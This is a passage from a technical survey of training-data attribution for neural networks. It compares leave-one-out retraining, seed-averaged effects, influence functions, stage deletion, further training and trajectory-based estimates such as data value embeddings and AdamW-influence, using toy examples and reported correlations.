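Removing B shifts the mean only half as far as removing A, but it narrows the spread by the same amount. Removal can also widen the spread. One example may be all that constrains a network on some kind of input, and without it, runs that used to give the same predictions there give different ones, possibly around the same average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an instance in an artificial regression task with one input variable. Removing the training point with the largest Wasserstein distance made the predictions at the test input much more variable but moved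 their average only modestly. Removing a different point moved the average most.

To see how often this matters, they ranked random subsets of training data by the effect of removing them, measured by actual retraining. The top 10% of subsets by change in mean shared 47% of its members with the top 10% by Wasserstein distance for the concrete data, and 54% for handwritten digits. The top 10% by change in mean and the top 10% by change in variance overlapped by only 8% and 11% respectively, while two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10% on average. In these tasks, knowing which data most affect the average outcome was of little use for finding the data that most affect its consistency.

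Changes in spread are also harder to predict. Of the methods tested in these experiments, only unrolled differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the training steps, captured changes in variance. The others included several versions of influence functions. The usual LDS does not reveal this weakness in the other methods because it scores predictions of the mean. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose a version that compares Wasserstein distances. It needs almost no extra computation because it uses the same retrained models.

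### What influence functions estimate

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer an account of what the influence-function formula estimates for a neural network after long training. They consider SGD with a suitably decaying learning rate, in runs whose parameters settle at a local minimum of the loss, and ask how the parameters would respond to a slightly lower weight on one example. They prove that, as training continues, this response converges to the influence function at whichever minimum the run has reached, plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The loss need not be convex, and different seeds may reach different minima. On the concrete task, the correlation between the effects predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions barely affected the measurement.

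On this reading, an influence function describes how to shift each trained model slightly so that the shifted models, as a collection, resemble models trained without the example. This may explain why influence functions are useful on average in deep learning even when they predict individual reruns badly. However, the theorem covers only runs that converge to a minimum, and language-model training often stops well before reaching one.

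Influence functions can also miss the effect of runs switching from one minimum to another. Suppose every run ends in one of two valleys, with a query loss of 0 in one and 1 in the other, and the seed decides which. With the example in the data, 50% of seeds end in the valley with loss 1; without it, 51% do. Removing the example therefore raises the expected loss by 0.01. But if the bottom of each valley stays where it is, the influence function is 0 for every model, because it describes movement within a valley, not the chance of ending up there. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which the final parameters follow a distribution concentrated on the lowest points of the loss, and the influence-function shift is the best small adjustment of its kind. That theorem assumes that the removed example has the same loss at all of those points, so removing it doesn't favor any of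 them.

### Averaging the answers from single runs

*MAGIC* argues that single-model attribution is the more general problem. A perfect method for it could predict the outcome for each of many seeds, and averaging those predictions would give the expected effect. The reverse does not work, since the effect of −0.5 for A, B, C in the toy run cannot be recovered from the average of −1.

The claim is correct for exact answers because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. The six fixed-run effects in the toy run are −0.5, −0.5, −0.75, −1, −1.5 and −1.75, and their mean is −1. The claim holds even when training is chaotic. In the two-valley example, suppose only 1% of seeds switch valleys, all into the valley with loss 1. The fixed-run effect is then 1 for those seeds and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.01.

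Both sides must fill the gap left by the removed example in the same way. If the fixed runs leave one batch an example short, their average is the expected effect of training with an incomplete batch, but fresh training on the smaller dataset would normally fill that batch. Finding how removal changes the spread of outcomes also requires the predicted outcome for each seed, not just the effect, because the variance of the effects is not the change in the variance of the outcomes.

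The claim is weaker for methods that estimate the effect from a derivative, such as *MAGIC*, which differentiates through training. In the two valleys, a tiny change in the example's weight leaves almost every run where it was, so the derivative is 0 for almost every seed. Averaging then gives 0 however many seeds the experimenter uses, but the true answer is 0.01. *MAGIC* is limited to training procedures whose outcome varies smoothly with the data weights, and it says many standard procedures fail this condition unless modified. Under that condition, jumps of this kind should be rare and averaging ought to work well.

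### Effects of the data and effects on the deployed model

Nguyen et al. and Mlodozeniec et al. want attribution to describe effects that belong to the data. If an example helps under one shuffle and hurts under another, they see little reason to credit or blame the example itself. This position suits someone choosing data for the next model, who will train it with new random choices and so has no use for an effect that depended on the old order.

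*MAGIC* instead aims to explain a model that already exists. The people affected by a deployed model deal with one set of parameters, and an average over models that nobody deployed may not be true of it. In the two valleys, removing the example would have switched a few rare models, raising their query loss from 0 to 1. The expected effect of 0.01 would mislead the developer of one of those models.

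Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use an experiment to argue for averaging. They trained ten image classifiers with different seeds on 50,000 photographs and used influence functions to choose 5,000 to remove. In one version, they chose a separate list for each seed, based on that seed's own model. In the other, they used a single list, based on predictions averaged over all ten models. After retraining with the same seeds, test accuracy improved in both versions, but it improved more with the averaged list, even though the separate lists were chosen for the individual seeds. However, an average of ten estimates is less noisy than one, and influence functions are known to predict single reruns poorly. The comparison is therefore good evidence about how to use influence functions, but weaker evidence that fixed-run effects are the wrong target.

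Chaotic training is a more serious problem for the fixed-run definition. If removing any example leads to an unrelated final model, the results with and without it are like two independent draws, and their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ whichever example is removed. If σ is ten times the expected effect, a typical fixed-run effect would then be about 14 times the expected one. The effect would still be real for that run, but removing almost any other example would have changed the result just as much. An experimenter can check for this by removing a few unrelated examples from the same run, one at a time. Unless removing the original example changes the result on the query much more than removing the others does, its fixed-run effect is mainly evidence that the run was sensitive to small changes.

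## Removing data from one stage, or starting from the finished model

Retraining a large language model from scratch costs too much for almost anyone who wants to attribute its behaviour to training examples. Some definitions of removal therefore involve rerunning only part of training, from a checkpoint saved between two stages. Others use only the finished model and its training data.

### Fine-tuning examples and pretraining examples

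If an example appeared only in fine-tuning, retraining without it doesn't require repeating pretraining. The experimenter loads the pretrained checkpoint, sets up the optimiser as in the original fine-tuning run, and fine-tunes on the remaining examples. The result applies only to that checkpoint, because another pretraining run might leave the model more or less sensitive to the same example, and averaging over fine-tuning seeds doesn't measure that variation.

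Removing a pretraining example takes more work, because the rerun has to include the rest of pretraining and every later stage. An experimenter who stops at the end of pretraining learns how the example affected the base model, but later stages can shrink or enlarge that effect in the final model.

The simplest way to repeat the later stages is to hold their data, order and settings fixed. But developers often plan one stage by looking at the model from the stage before. They may pick the pretraining checkpoint with the best test scores, stop fine-tuning when the loss on held-out data stops falling, or ask people to rate answers that the model wrote. Without the example, some of these decisions and data might have been different. Holding the later stages fixed therefore measures the example's effect given the fine-tuning that actually took place. To find out what model the developer would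 have ended up with, the experimenter has to rerun the decisions too. The difference between these two experiments is Rege's distinction between replay and recollection on a larger scale.

### One document in both stages

Suppose the toy run A, B, C is pretraining, and fine-tuning then uses A again followed by a new example, D = 2, at the same learning rate. There are now three ways to remove A.

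| A removed from | θ after pretraining | θ after fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 1.5 | 2.375 | |
| Fine-tuning only | 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.625 |
| Pretraining only | 1 | 2.25 | −0.125 |
| Both stages | 1 | 1.5 | −0.875 |

Removing A from pretraining alone has little effect, because fine-tuning on A largely makes up for the loss. The effects of removing A from each stage separately add up to −0.75, which is smaller in magnitude than the −0.875 effect of removing it from both. There is no single figure for pretraining's share, because the effect of removing A from pretraining is −0.125 if fine-tuning includes A and −0.25 if it doesn't (1.75 against 1.5).

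In a real network the stages could also depend on each other in the opposite way. If fine-tuning on a document only brings out what the model learned from it in pretraining, removing the document from either stage might eliminate most of the behaviour, and the two separate effects would add up to more than the effect of removing it from both. An author who asks how much a document contributed to the model needs the effect of removing it from both stages, while a developer deciding whether it belonged in the fine-tuning set needs only the effect of removing it from fine-tuning.

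### Deleting a whole stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model would have behaved without the updates from an entire stage of training. A stage can be any set of update steps. In the altered run, the model skips those steps, leaving its parameters and momentum (the running average of past gradients) unchanged, and takes all other steps as usual. The stage's effect is the actual model's performance minus the altered model's, so a positive effect on the log-likelihood of the right answer means that the stage helped.

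Skipping a stage removes its training time as well as its data. Zhang and colleagues do this deliberately because they want to credit the whole update, not just the examples. When they cut the learning rate tenfold partway through training a small digit classifier, the estimated effects of the later steps fell. A positive effect therefore doesn't show that a stage's data were especially good, since the same number of steps on other data might have helped as much.

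To check their estimates, they save a checkpoint at each stage boundary. To delete the second of three stages, they load the checkpoint from the end of the first and run the third with its original data and hyperparameters. Momentum starts empty and the learning-rate schedule starts from the beginning, because in practice each stage is usually a separate job. The formal definition instead carries momentum from the first stage into the third, so its altered run differs slightly from this one. To remove updates within a single run, such as those from five batches of mislabelled digits, they skip the updates but keep advancing the learning-rate schedule, so later steps have their original learning rates. Momentum doesn't change during the skipped steps because the program never computes their gradients.

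Their estimator, the AA-Score, avoids retraining. It starts from the change that step t made to the model and follows this change through the rest of the recorded run. For plain SGD, a small displacement before step k becomes M_k = I − η_k H_k times as large after it, where H_k is the Hessian of that step's loss. The estimated effect of step t on the performance measure γ is then

∇γ(θ_K)ᵀ M_{K−1} … M_{t+1} (θ_{t+1} − θ_t)

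where θ_K is the final model. The full version has extra terms for momentum and weight decay (a constant pull of the parameters towards zero). Only ∇γ depends on the test input, so the rest needs computing once. The estimate for a stage is the sum over its steps.

In the toy run, each M is 0.5. The step on A moves the parameter by 2, and two later steps each halve this, giving 0.5, the exact effect of removing A. Summing the estimates over a stage is less reliable. If A and B form one stage, their estimates are 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0, but skipping both steps ends the run at 1 instead of 1.5, a true effect of 0.5. The sum is wrong because it halves A's displacement at the step on B, which the altered run also skips. In the proof of their error bound, Zhang and colleagues multiply by M only at steps that the altered run takes, so the bound covers that version of the estimate and not the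 plain sum. In the toy run, that version gives (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct.

The bound grows with the square of the total size of the stage's updates, and it can grow exponentially with the number of steps since the stage began. Both factors make pretraining the hard case. The paper's main tests use three-stage training on smaller tasks. The table gives the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining.

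| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity of online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

An adapted version of Wang and colleagues' method, which assumes plain SGD, scored lower in eight of the nine cases. Each correlation is computed over test inputs for one deleted stage, so a high value means the estimate identifies the inputs that the stage affected most. It doesn't show whether the estimated effects are the right size or whether the method ranks the stages correctly. The 0.74 for the last X-ray stage also matters less than it seems, because the model without that stage is the checkpoint saved just before it, so nobody needs to estimate it.

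Another experiment comes closer to testing the ranking. Zhang and colleagues divided a run on the face photographs into ten stages and estimated how much each stage increased the hair-colour classifier's reliance on gender. Retraining without the two stages with the highest estimates lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and retraining without the stage with the lowest estimate raised it by 0.086.

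None of these experiments removes a stage of language-model pretraining. The largest model in the timing tests had 410 million parameters, but the run trained only a small added set of them. Zhang and colleagues describe applying the method to large models as an open question. The method also scores whole updates rather than individual examples. When they spread tampered images evenly over all batches in one test, the scores separated tampered batches from ordinary ones less well. Tracing one document through several stages requires an example-level method such as SOURCE, by Bae, Lin and colleagues.

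### What influence functions track in a neural network

People who download a published model usually have no earlier checkpoint to return to. Influence functions need only the finished model and the training data, but the standard formula assumes that the model is at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. For neural networks, practitioners replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses. They also add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse.

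In 2022 this practice had a poor reputation because the scores often failed to match leave-one-out retraining. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) went from retraining to the influence score in five steps, changing one thing at each step.

| Difference | What changes at this step | What affects its size |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the finished parameters, not the original initialisation | Grows when more examples are missing |
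| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the parameters near their finished values, as damping does | Grows with damping |
| Non-convergence gap | A new loss, already at its minimum for the finished model, replaces the training loss | Shrinks with longer training |
| Linearisation error | A straight-line estimate replaces the exact solution | Shrinks in wider networks and with damping, grows sharply when more examples are missing |
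| Solver error | An approximate calculation replaces the exact matrix inverse | Shrinks with damping |

They measured each difference by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data. In logistic regression, a simple convex model, all five differences were small. In the neural networks, the first three dominated, and for most networks the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. For a small language model that stopped training after ten epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest of the five.

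A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how the warm-start gap arises. Example P has zero loss when a + b = 2, and example Q has zero loss when a = 2. Training on both leads to a = 2, b = 0. Retraining on P alone from a = b = 0 changes both parameters equally and ends at a = b = 1. Training on P alone from the finished model changes nothing, because P already has zero loss there. Removing Q therefore changes a by −1 if retraining starts from a = b = 0, and by 0 if it starts from the finished model, which is also the change the influence function gives.

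After the first three changes, what remains is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Write θˢ for the finished parameters, whether or not training converged. The PBRF for removing example z is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from its value at θˢ. For common losses, minimising the first term is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions at θˢ in place of the original labels. The second term raises the loss on z, and the third penalises distance from θˢ. So the PBRF describes how the finished model would change if its loss on z were raised while its other predictions and its parameters stayed as close as possible to what they were.

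The toy run stopped at 1.5, short of the minimum at 2. Retraining from there without A leads to 1. This change of −0.5 combines two effects, because removing A lowers the parameter and the extra training raises it. The PBRF excludes the effect of extra training by treating 1.5 as already optimal. Without damping, it moves the parameter to 0.25, a change of −1.25. The influence function without damping predicts −0.83, so the linearisation error is large here. With λ = 0.5, the PBRF changes the parameter by −0.71.

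Bae and colleagues tested the match by removing 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. For each definition of removal, the table shows the correlation between the change in test loss that the influence function predicted and the actual change.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
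| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question from the usual one. The last column supports the claim of accuracy, although the rank correlations are lower for some networks (0.52 for LeNet). But the PBRF was designed to be what influence functions approximate, so a good match shows only that the approximation is close, not that the PBRF is worth knowing. The first column is weaker evidence because, with 20 removals, unrelated numbers give a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, and single retraining runs are noisy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later found much better agreement after averaging over many seeds, so a poor match with one rerun doesn't rule out a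 match with the average.

The PBRF has remained the usual account. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents influence functions through it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss–Newton formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. The formula is exact for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but a full removal still involves linearisation error, which can be serious. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that even for simple models, influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a set of examples when the model has about as many parameters as examples or more.

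### Further training

A more direct way to probe a finished model is to keep training it. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues did this with a text classifier and an image classifier in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023). They continued training from a saved checkpoint with one example down-weighted, using the same batches as in an unaltered run, and checked how well influence scores predicted the difference in test loss between the two runs. For the text model, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For the image model, it was never high, and it also declined.

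They explain that this happens because two runs that differ by a small change in the loss can separate exponentially as training continues, at which point a straight-line estimate no longer holds. They conclude that influence functions predict the result of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for them.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, turn further training into a standard for judging other methods. Someone who holds only the final model, they argue, cannot "go back in time" to find out what an example contributed. They therefore ask how sensitive the model is to the example now. They object to the PBRF as a standard because its unusual loss is tailored to influence functions, whereas further training uses an ordinary one. Their definition of sensitivity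 is

E[f(θˢ trained further without z) − f(θˢ trained further on all the data)]

where f is the measurement on the query. Subtracting the second term corrects for drift, the change that further training causes in an unconverged model even with nothing removed. In the toy run, further training to the minimum leads from 1.5 to 1 without A and to 2 with it. The uncorrected change is −0.5, and the corrected one is −1. The average E runs over the random order of the batches in further training, which Wei and colleagues treat as a nuisance. They used 100 orders.

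The experiments differ from this definition in two ways. First, they spread the removal evenly over training by subtracting a small multiple of z's loss in every batch, instead of leaving z out of its own batch. Second, the main results subtract the average outcome over all the removals tested, because for some datasets the drift correction left an error that was common to all examples and varied from epoch to epoch. The resulting scores sum to zero, so they show which tested examples matter more than the others but not whether any matters much.

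Several existing methods approximate this standard. If further training moves the parameters only slightly, a first-order approximation gives the dot product of the training example's gradient and the query's gradient at the final model, and a second-order approximation gives the damped influence function. Neither derivation needs a convex loss or a converged model. Wei and colleagues compared eight methods with actual further training on four tabular datasets, one image task and one text task, removing 50 or 100 examples from each.

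Gradient dot products matched further training well at first, but less well as it went on. Influence functions held up better over longer training but never matched it as well as the dot products did at their best. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tables. Averaging over more orders improved the match, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20. The text task alone took about 1,000 GPU-hours, so the standard is useful for testing methods but takes too much compute for routine attribution.

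On two of the tables, Wei and colleagues also compared the same scores with leave-one-out retraining from scratch and found almost no correlation. One of these tables was about concrete strength, the task on which Mlodozeniec and colleagues got a good match by averaging over seeds. The two results may differ because of noise, the choice of examples or the methods, and neither establishes how well final-model scores predict average retraining.

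### Which of these count as removal

Resuming from the checkpoint before a deleted stage counts as removal, because the new model has never taken the deleted steps. Fine-tuning again without an example also counts if pretraining never used that example. The PBRF and further training instead measure the finished model's present sensitivity to an example. Both start from parameters that the example has already helped to shape, and neither undoes its earlier effects. Wei and colleagues accept this limit and describe sensitivity as a localised notion of contribution. Further training and retraining, both run to convergence, give the same result only for strictly convex losses.

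The difference matters most for an example that the model has learned well. Its gradient is close to zero, so leaving it out of further training changes little, even if the model learned something from it early in training that it could not have learned elsewhere. Wei and colleagues mention this saturation as a difficulty. A low sensitivity score is therefore poor evidence that the model would have turned out much the same if it had never trained on the example.

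A forum post, *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out*, asks what such scores can be used for. Bae and colleagues reply that many applications, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact retraining. Wei and colleagues tested this by flipping the labels of 20% of the examples under study and ranking all of those examples by sensitivity. The ranking's score for identifying the flipped labels was 0.995 on the text task but only 0.76 and 0.63 on two tabular datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

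Measurements around a finished model may still partly predict the effect of removing an example. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with covariances estimated over the loss landscape near the final parameters, and reports state-of-the-art predictions of the results of retraining experiments.

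## Skipping one example at one training step

If the developer kept a full record of a training run, an experimenter can go back to the step that used an example, leave the example out of that step, and replay every later step.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced this kind of removal in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to find harmful training examples. Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum, but training often stops earlier, so they compared two runs of SGD instead. The altered run has the same initial parameters, batches and learning rates as the original, but it omits the example from every batch that contained it and still divides by the original batch size. They called the resulting difference in parameters SGD-influence, which is defined at every step, whether or not the model has converged.

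Wang and colleagues narrowed the removal to a single step and measured it by the loss L on a query q. Suppose step t of a run used example z. If θ_T is the final model and θ′_T is the final model of the replay without z at step t, then

trajectory-specific leave-one-out = L(q, θ′_T) − L(q, θ_T)

Both definitions remove the same thing when training uses each example once. When training repeats the data, Hara and colleagues remove every occurrence, while Wang and colleagues remove one. Replaying the run gives the exact effect of a removal, but each removal needs its own replay, so both papers estimate the effect with calculus.

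### The first-order formula

The derivation turns the removal into a gradual change. Give z a weight of 1 − ε at step t, so that ε = 0 is the recorded run and ε = 1 is the run without z. Let v be the rate at which the parameters change as ε moves away from 0. Immediately after step t,

v_{t+1} = η_t ∇L(z, θ_t)

because leaving z out cancels the move that z would have caused. At a later step k the batch is the same in both runs, but the program evaluates its gradient at slightly different parameters. Differentiating the SGD update gives

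v_{k+1} = v_k − η_k H_k v_k = (I − η_k H_k) v_k

where H_k is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Repeating this up to the end of training, and multiplying by the query's gradient at the final model, gives the estimate:

effect ≈ η_t ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

If the training program averages gradients over a batch, H_k is the average Hessian and the whole expression must be divided by the batch size.

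The last factor, ∇L(z, θ_t), is the example's gradient at the step when training used it, whereas an influence function uses the gradient at the final model. The learning rate η_t sets how far that gradient moved the parameters. The product in the middle describes how the rest of training altered this initial change. It is the same chain of matrices that the AA-Score applies to the update from a whole step. The query's gradient picks out the part of the final change that affects the query, so an example can move the parameters a long way and still have no estimated effect.

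In the toy run A, B, C, the formula predicts that leaving out A changes the final parameter by −0.5, because the steps on B and C each halve the initial change of −2. For a query of value 2, the loss gradient at the final parameter of 1.5 is −0.5. The formula therefore predicts that removing A raises the loss by (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25.

The true rise is 0.375, from 0.125 to 0.5. The formula predicts the parameter exactly, since the replay without A ends at 1, so all of the error comes from the query loss. That loss is curved, and the formula approximates it with the tangent line at 1.5. This omits half the curvature times the square of the parameter change, ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125. Here the formula equals the exact derivative of the run, so a more precise derivative would not remove the error.

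This error can give the predicted change in loss the wrong sign. For a query of value 1.3, the formula predicts that removing A lowers the loss by 0.1, but the loss rises by 0.025 because the parameter moves past the query and ends up farther from it. One example in a large batch usually moves the parameters much less than A does, so the squared term matters less.

A neural network adds another source of error. The matrices H_k come from the recorded run, but the run without z passes through different parameters, where the curvature may differ. The toy loss avoids this error because its curvature is 1 everywhere.

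### How later steps shrink or amplify a change

In the toy run, the model without A has a parameter of 0 before the step on B and stays there because its gradient is zero. The model with A starts the step at 2 and moves to 1. The same batch changes the two parameters by different amounts, which halves the distance between them.

In a network with many parameters, how much of the change remains depends on its direction. Along a direction in which the batch's loss has curvature h, one step multiplies the change by 1 − ηh. The table shows how much would remain after 100 steps if the direction, the curvature and the learning rate η stayed the same.

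| Learning rate × curvature | Factor per step | Fraction left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 2.01 | −1.01 | 2.7 |

Later training steps remove almost all of an early change in steep directions, where the loss curves sharply upward, and preserve it in flat ones. Where the loss curves downward, the change grows, because the models trained with and without the skipped example are on either side of a ridge and each step moves them further apart. The change also grows when the learning rate is so high that each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands further from it than it started. Steep directions differ between real batches, so a change can survive one step and lose most of its size in the next.

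The same product connects this definition with influence functions. Wang and colleagues simplify the run by holding the learning rate constant and fixing the parameters and curvature at those of the final model. They then average the formula over every step at which z might have appeared. In one dimension, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature of 1, the steps, counted back from the last, contribute 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 1, the inverse of the curvature. In general, the sum approaches H⁻¹, the matrix in the influence function. On this account, an influence function averages over the positions an example could have had, under assumptions that real training violates.

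### Error bounds and early tests

Hara and colleagues proved two bounds on the error in the estimated parameter change. For strongly convex losses, the bound shrinks as later steps reduce the change. This guarantee is weak because the bound is larger than the largest true change that the same proof allows, so an estimate of zero would also satisfy it. For non-convex losses, the bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

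Wang and colleagues derived a bound that doesn't grow with the length of training. It requires the loss to flatten during training and the learning rate at step t to be proportional to 1/√(Tt), where T is the total number of steps. Under that schedule, longer runs take smaller steps, so the learning rates add up to less than a fixed total however many steps there are. Real schedules may not work like this, so tests against actual removals are more informative than either bound.

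For such a test, Hara and colleagues drew 200 training examples from each of three datasets: a table of income data, posts from two newsgroups, and images of handwritten ones and sevens. They left out each example in turn and compared the results with their estimates using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the same order in both rankings. For logistic regression, tau was 0.93 to 0.95 for their estimates and 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a network with two layers of eight units, tau for their estimates fell to 0.75 on the income data and 0.45 on the other two datasets, while influence functions scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 on the three datasets, in the order listed above. They compared their estimates with the true parameter change multiplied by the query's gradient, so the test doesn't measure the kind of error that caused the whole gap in the toy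 run.

These runs used each example several times, and Hara and colleagues added up the estimates for its occurrences. As in the toy run with two passes, this sum generally differs from the effect of removing all the occurrences together.

They also used the scores to clean datasets of digits and photographs, removing the images with the most harmful scores and retraining. Test error fell significantly when they removed between 10 and 1,000 digits, or between 10 and 100 photographs. In the main experiment, however, the new runs left these images out only in the last of 20 epochs. The improved models had still trained on each of these images 19 times, so the result concerns late occurrences of the images more than the images themselves.

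### Data value embedding

Hara and colleagues' method works backwards through the training run. It starts with the query's gradient, multiplies it by one step's matrix at a time, and at each step takes the dot product with the gradients of the examples used in that step. A single backward pass scores every example, but each new query needs another pass, and the program has to store the parameters from every step. For a model with 410 million parameters at four bytes each, storing them for 20,000 steps would take about 33 terabytes.

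Wang and colleagues compute everything except the query's gradient in advance. For each use of an example, they store a vector called the data value embedding, which is the estimated change in the final parameters from skipping that use. The score for any query is the dot product of this embedding and the query's gradient.

To compute the embeddings, the paper replaces each Hessian with a form of the Gauss–Newton matrix. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the Hessian of an example's loss has two parts. One is the gradient multiplied by its own transpose, ggᵀ. The other depends on how the predicted probability curves as the parameters change, and the paper drops it by assuming that the probability changes almost linearly. This simplification doesn't carry over to other losses. At the toy run's step on B, where the gradient is 2, it would give a curvature of 4 instead of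 1.

Writing E(z, t) for the embedding of example z used at step t, and g for the gradient of each example when it was used, the approximation gives

E(z, t) = η_t g_z − η_t Σ (g_z′ · g_z) E(z′, k)

where the sum covers every example z′ at every later step k. The embeddings at the last step are just the learning rate times the gradient. The program then moves backwards one step at a time, keeping the sum in a single running matrix.

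The formula also shows why similar later examples reduce an earlier one's effect. The dot product g_z′ · g_z is large when the two examples push the parameters the same way, and the program then subtracts a large multiple of the later embedding. Without z, the model would predict z′ less well, so z′ would have a larger gradient and partly compensate for the absence of z. Suppose the learning rate times the squared length of z's gradient is 0.1 and ten later examples have the same gradient as z. Each multiplies the effect of z by 0.9, so about 35% remains after all ten. A later example whose gradient is at right angles to z's does not reduce the effect of z.

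The Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative curvature, so the embeddings don't capture growth where the loss curves downward. They can show amplification only through overshooting.

Full-size gradients would take too much space, so the program compresses them by random projection to 1,024 numbers per layer and treats the layers as independent. For a 410-million-parameter model, the stored vectors took 171 gigabytes. Computing them after training was 16 times faster than preparing scores with LoGRA, an efficient version of influence functions that has to recompute every example's gradient at the final model. This comparison excludes the time spent saving gradients during training.

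Wang and colleagues checked the estimates for 100 removals by replaying the training of small digit classifiers with plain SGD. For a convolutional network trained for ten epochs, the rank correlation between the estimates and the replays was 0.82 when they removed an image from the last epoch and 0.68 when they removed it from all ten.

### Three periods of influence

Wang and colleagues then trained Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, on 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They scored each example by its influence on the final model's loss on held-out text, then averaged the scores in each batch. The averages were high for a very short period at the start, stayed much lower through a long stretch of early and middle training, and then rose gradually until the end.

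They explain the pattern by gradient size. Early gradients are large and move the parameters a long way, and because gradients then shrink quickly, later steps have too little curvature to erase those moves. Once gradient sizes level off, examples have similar initial effects, and the effects of earlier examples shrink more because more steps follow them.

This can change which training example scores highest for a query. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three epochs and used one of the training texts, about a military video game, as the query. After the second and third epochs, that text had the highest score. After the first, a passage about the history of war scored higher, because training had used the game text during the low period.

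Each score in the three-period curve is divided by the learning rate of its batch. To predict the effect of leaving out a batch, its score must be multiplied by that learning rate again. In this run, the learning rate rose for 2,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. The late rise in the scores therefore means that a late batch has more effect per unit of learning rate, but its total effect may still be smaller. The last period disappeared when an already pretrained GPT-2 continued training on the Pile, but not when the same model trained on the smaller Wikipedia dataset for three epochs.

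A data-selection experiment tests whether the periods are useful. At each selection step, the program draws twice as many examples as it needs and keeps the half whose gradients best match the gradient on held-out text. Selecting this way only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout. Selecting only in the opening period, less than 4% of training, gave about half. This is good evidence that selection helped little in the middle of that run. It is less direct evidence about removal, since the model went through the whole dataset under every strategy and selection changed only the order of the examples.

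### Models trained with AdamW

The Pythia run used AdamW, but the formula describes plain SGD. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat SGD as a practical stand-in. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this costs, as part of a wider analysis of why such estimates go wrong. They sort the errors into three groups:

- The formula may not match the training procedure, for instance its optimiser or learning-rate schedule.
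- The formula may match the procedure but approximate its effects, as a straight-line estimate does.
- Rounding and non-deterministic hardware may change the result, which also happens in real retraining.

They found that the optimiser was the most important mismatch. For each parameter, AdamW divides its running average of gradients by the square root of its running average of squared gradients. Removing an example changes both averages. With a typical setting, only a tenth of the example's gradient enters the average of gradients at the step that uses it. The SGD formula applies the whole effect at once and leaves out the division.

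AdamW-influence reduces the example's weight in the gradient and tracks the resulting changes in the parameters and in AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square. At step t, if g is the batch gradient and g_z is the part of it due to example z, the average of the gradient changes by −(1 − β₁)g_z and the average of its square changes by −2(1 − β₂)g g_z, with g and g_z multiplied parameter by parameter. Here β₁ and β₂ are the fractions of the old averages that AdamW keeps at each step. Every later step applies one matrix to all three changes together, which takes about three times the computation and working memory of the SGD version. Because random projection would mix parameters that AdamW scales separately, the program keeps a random subset of the parameters instead.

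Deng and colleagues compared both formulas with real step removals. The table lists the rank correlations, ordered from highest to lowest learning rate.

| Model and data | Learning rates | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.79 | 0.08, 0.24, 0.72 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 | 0.09, 0.51, 0.79 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.53 |
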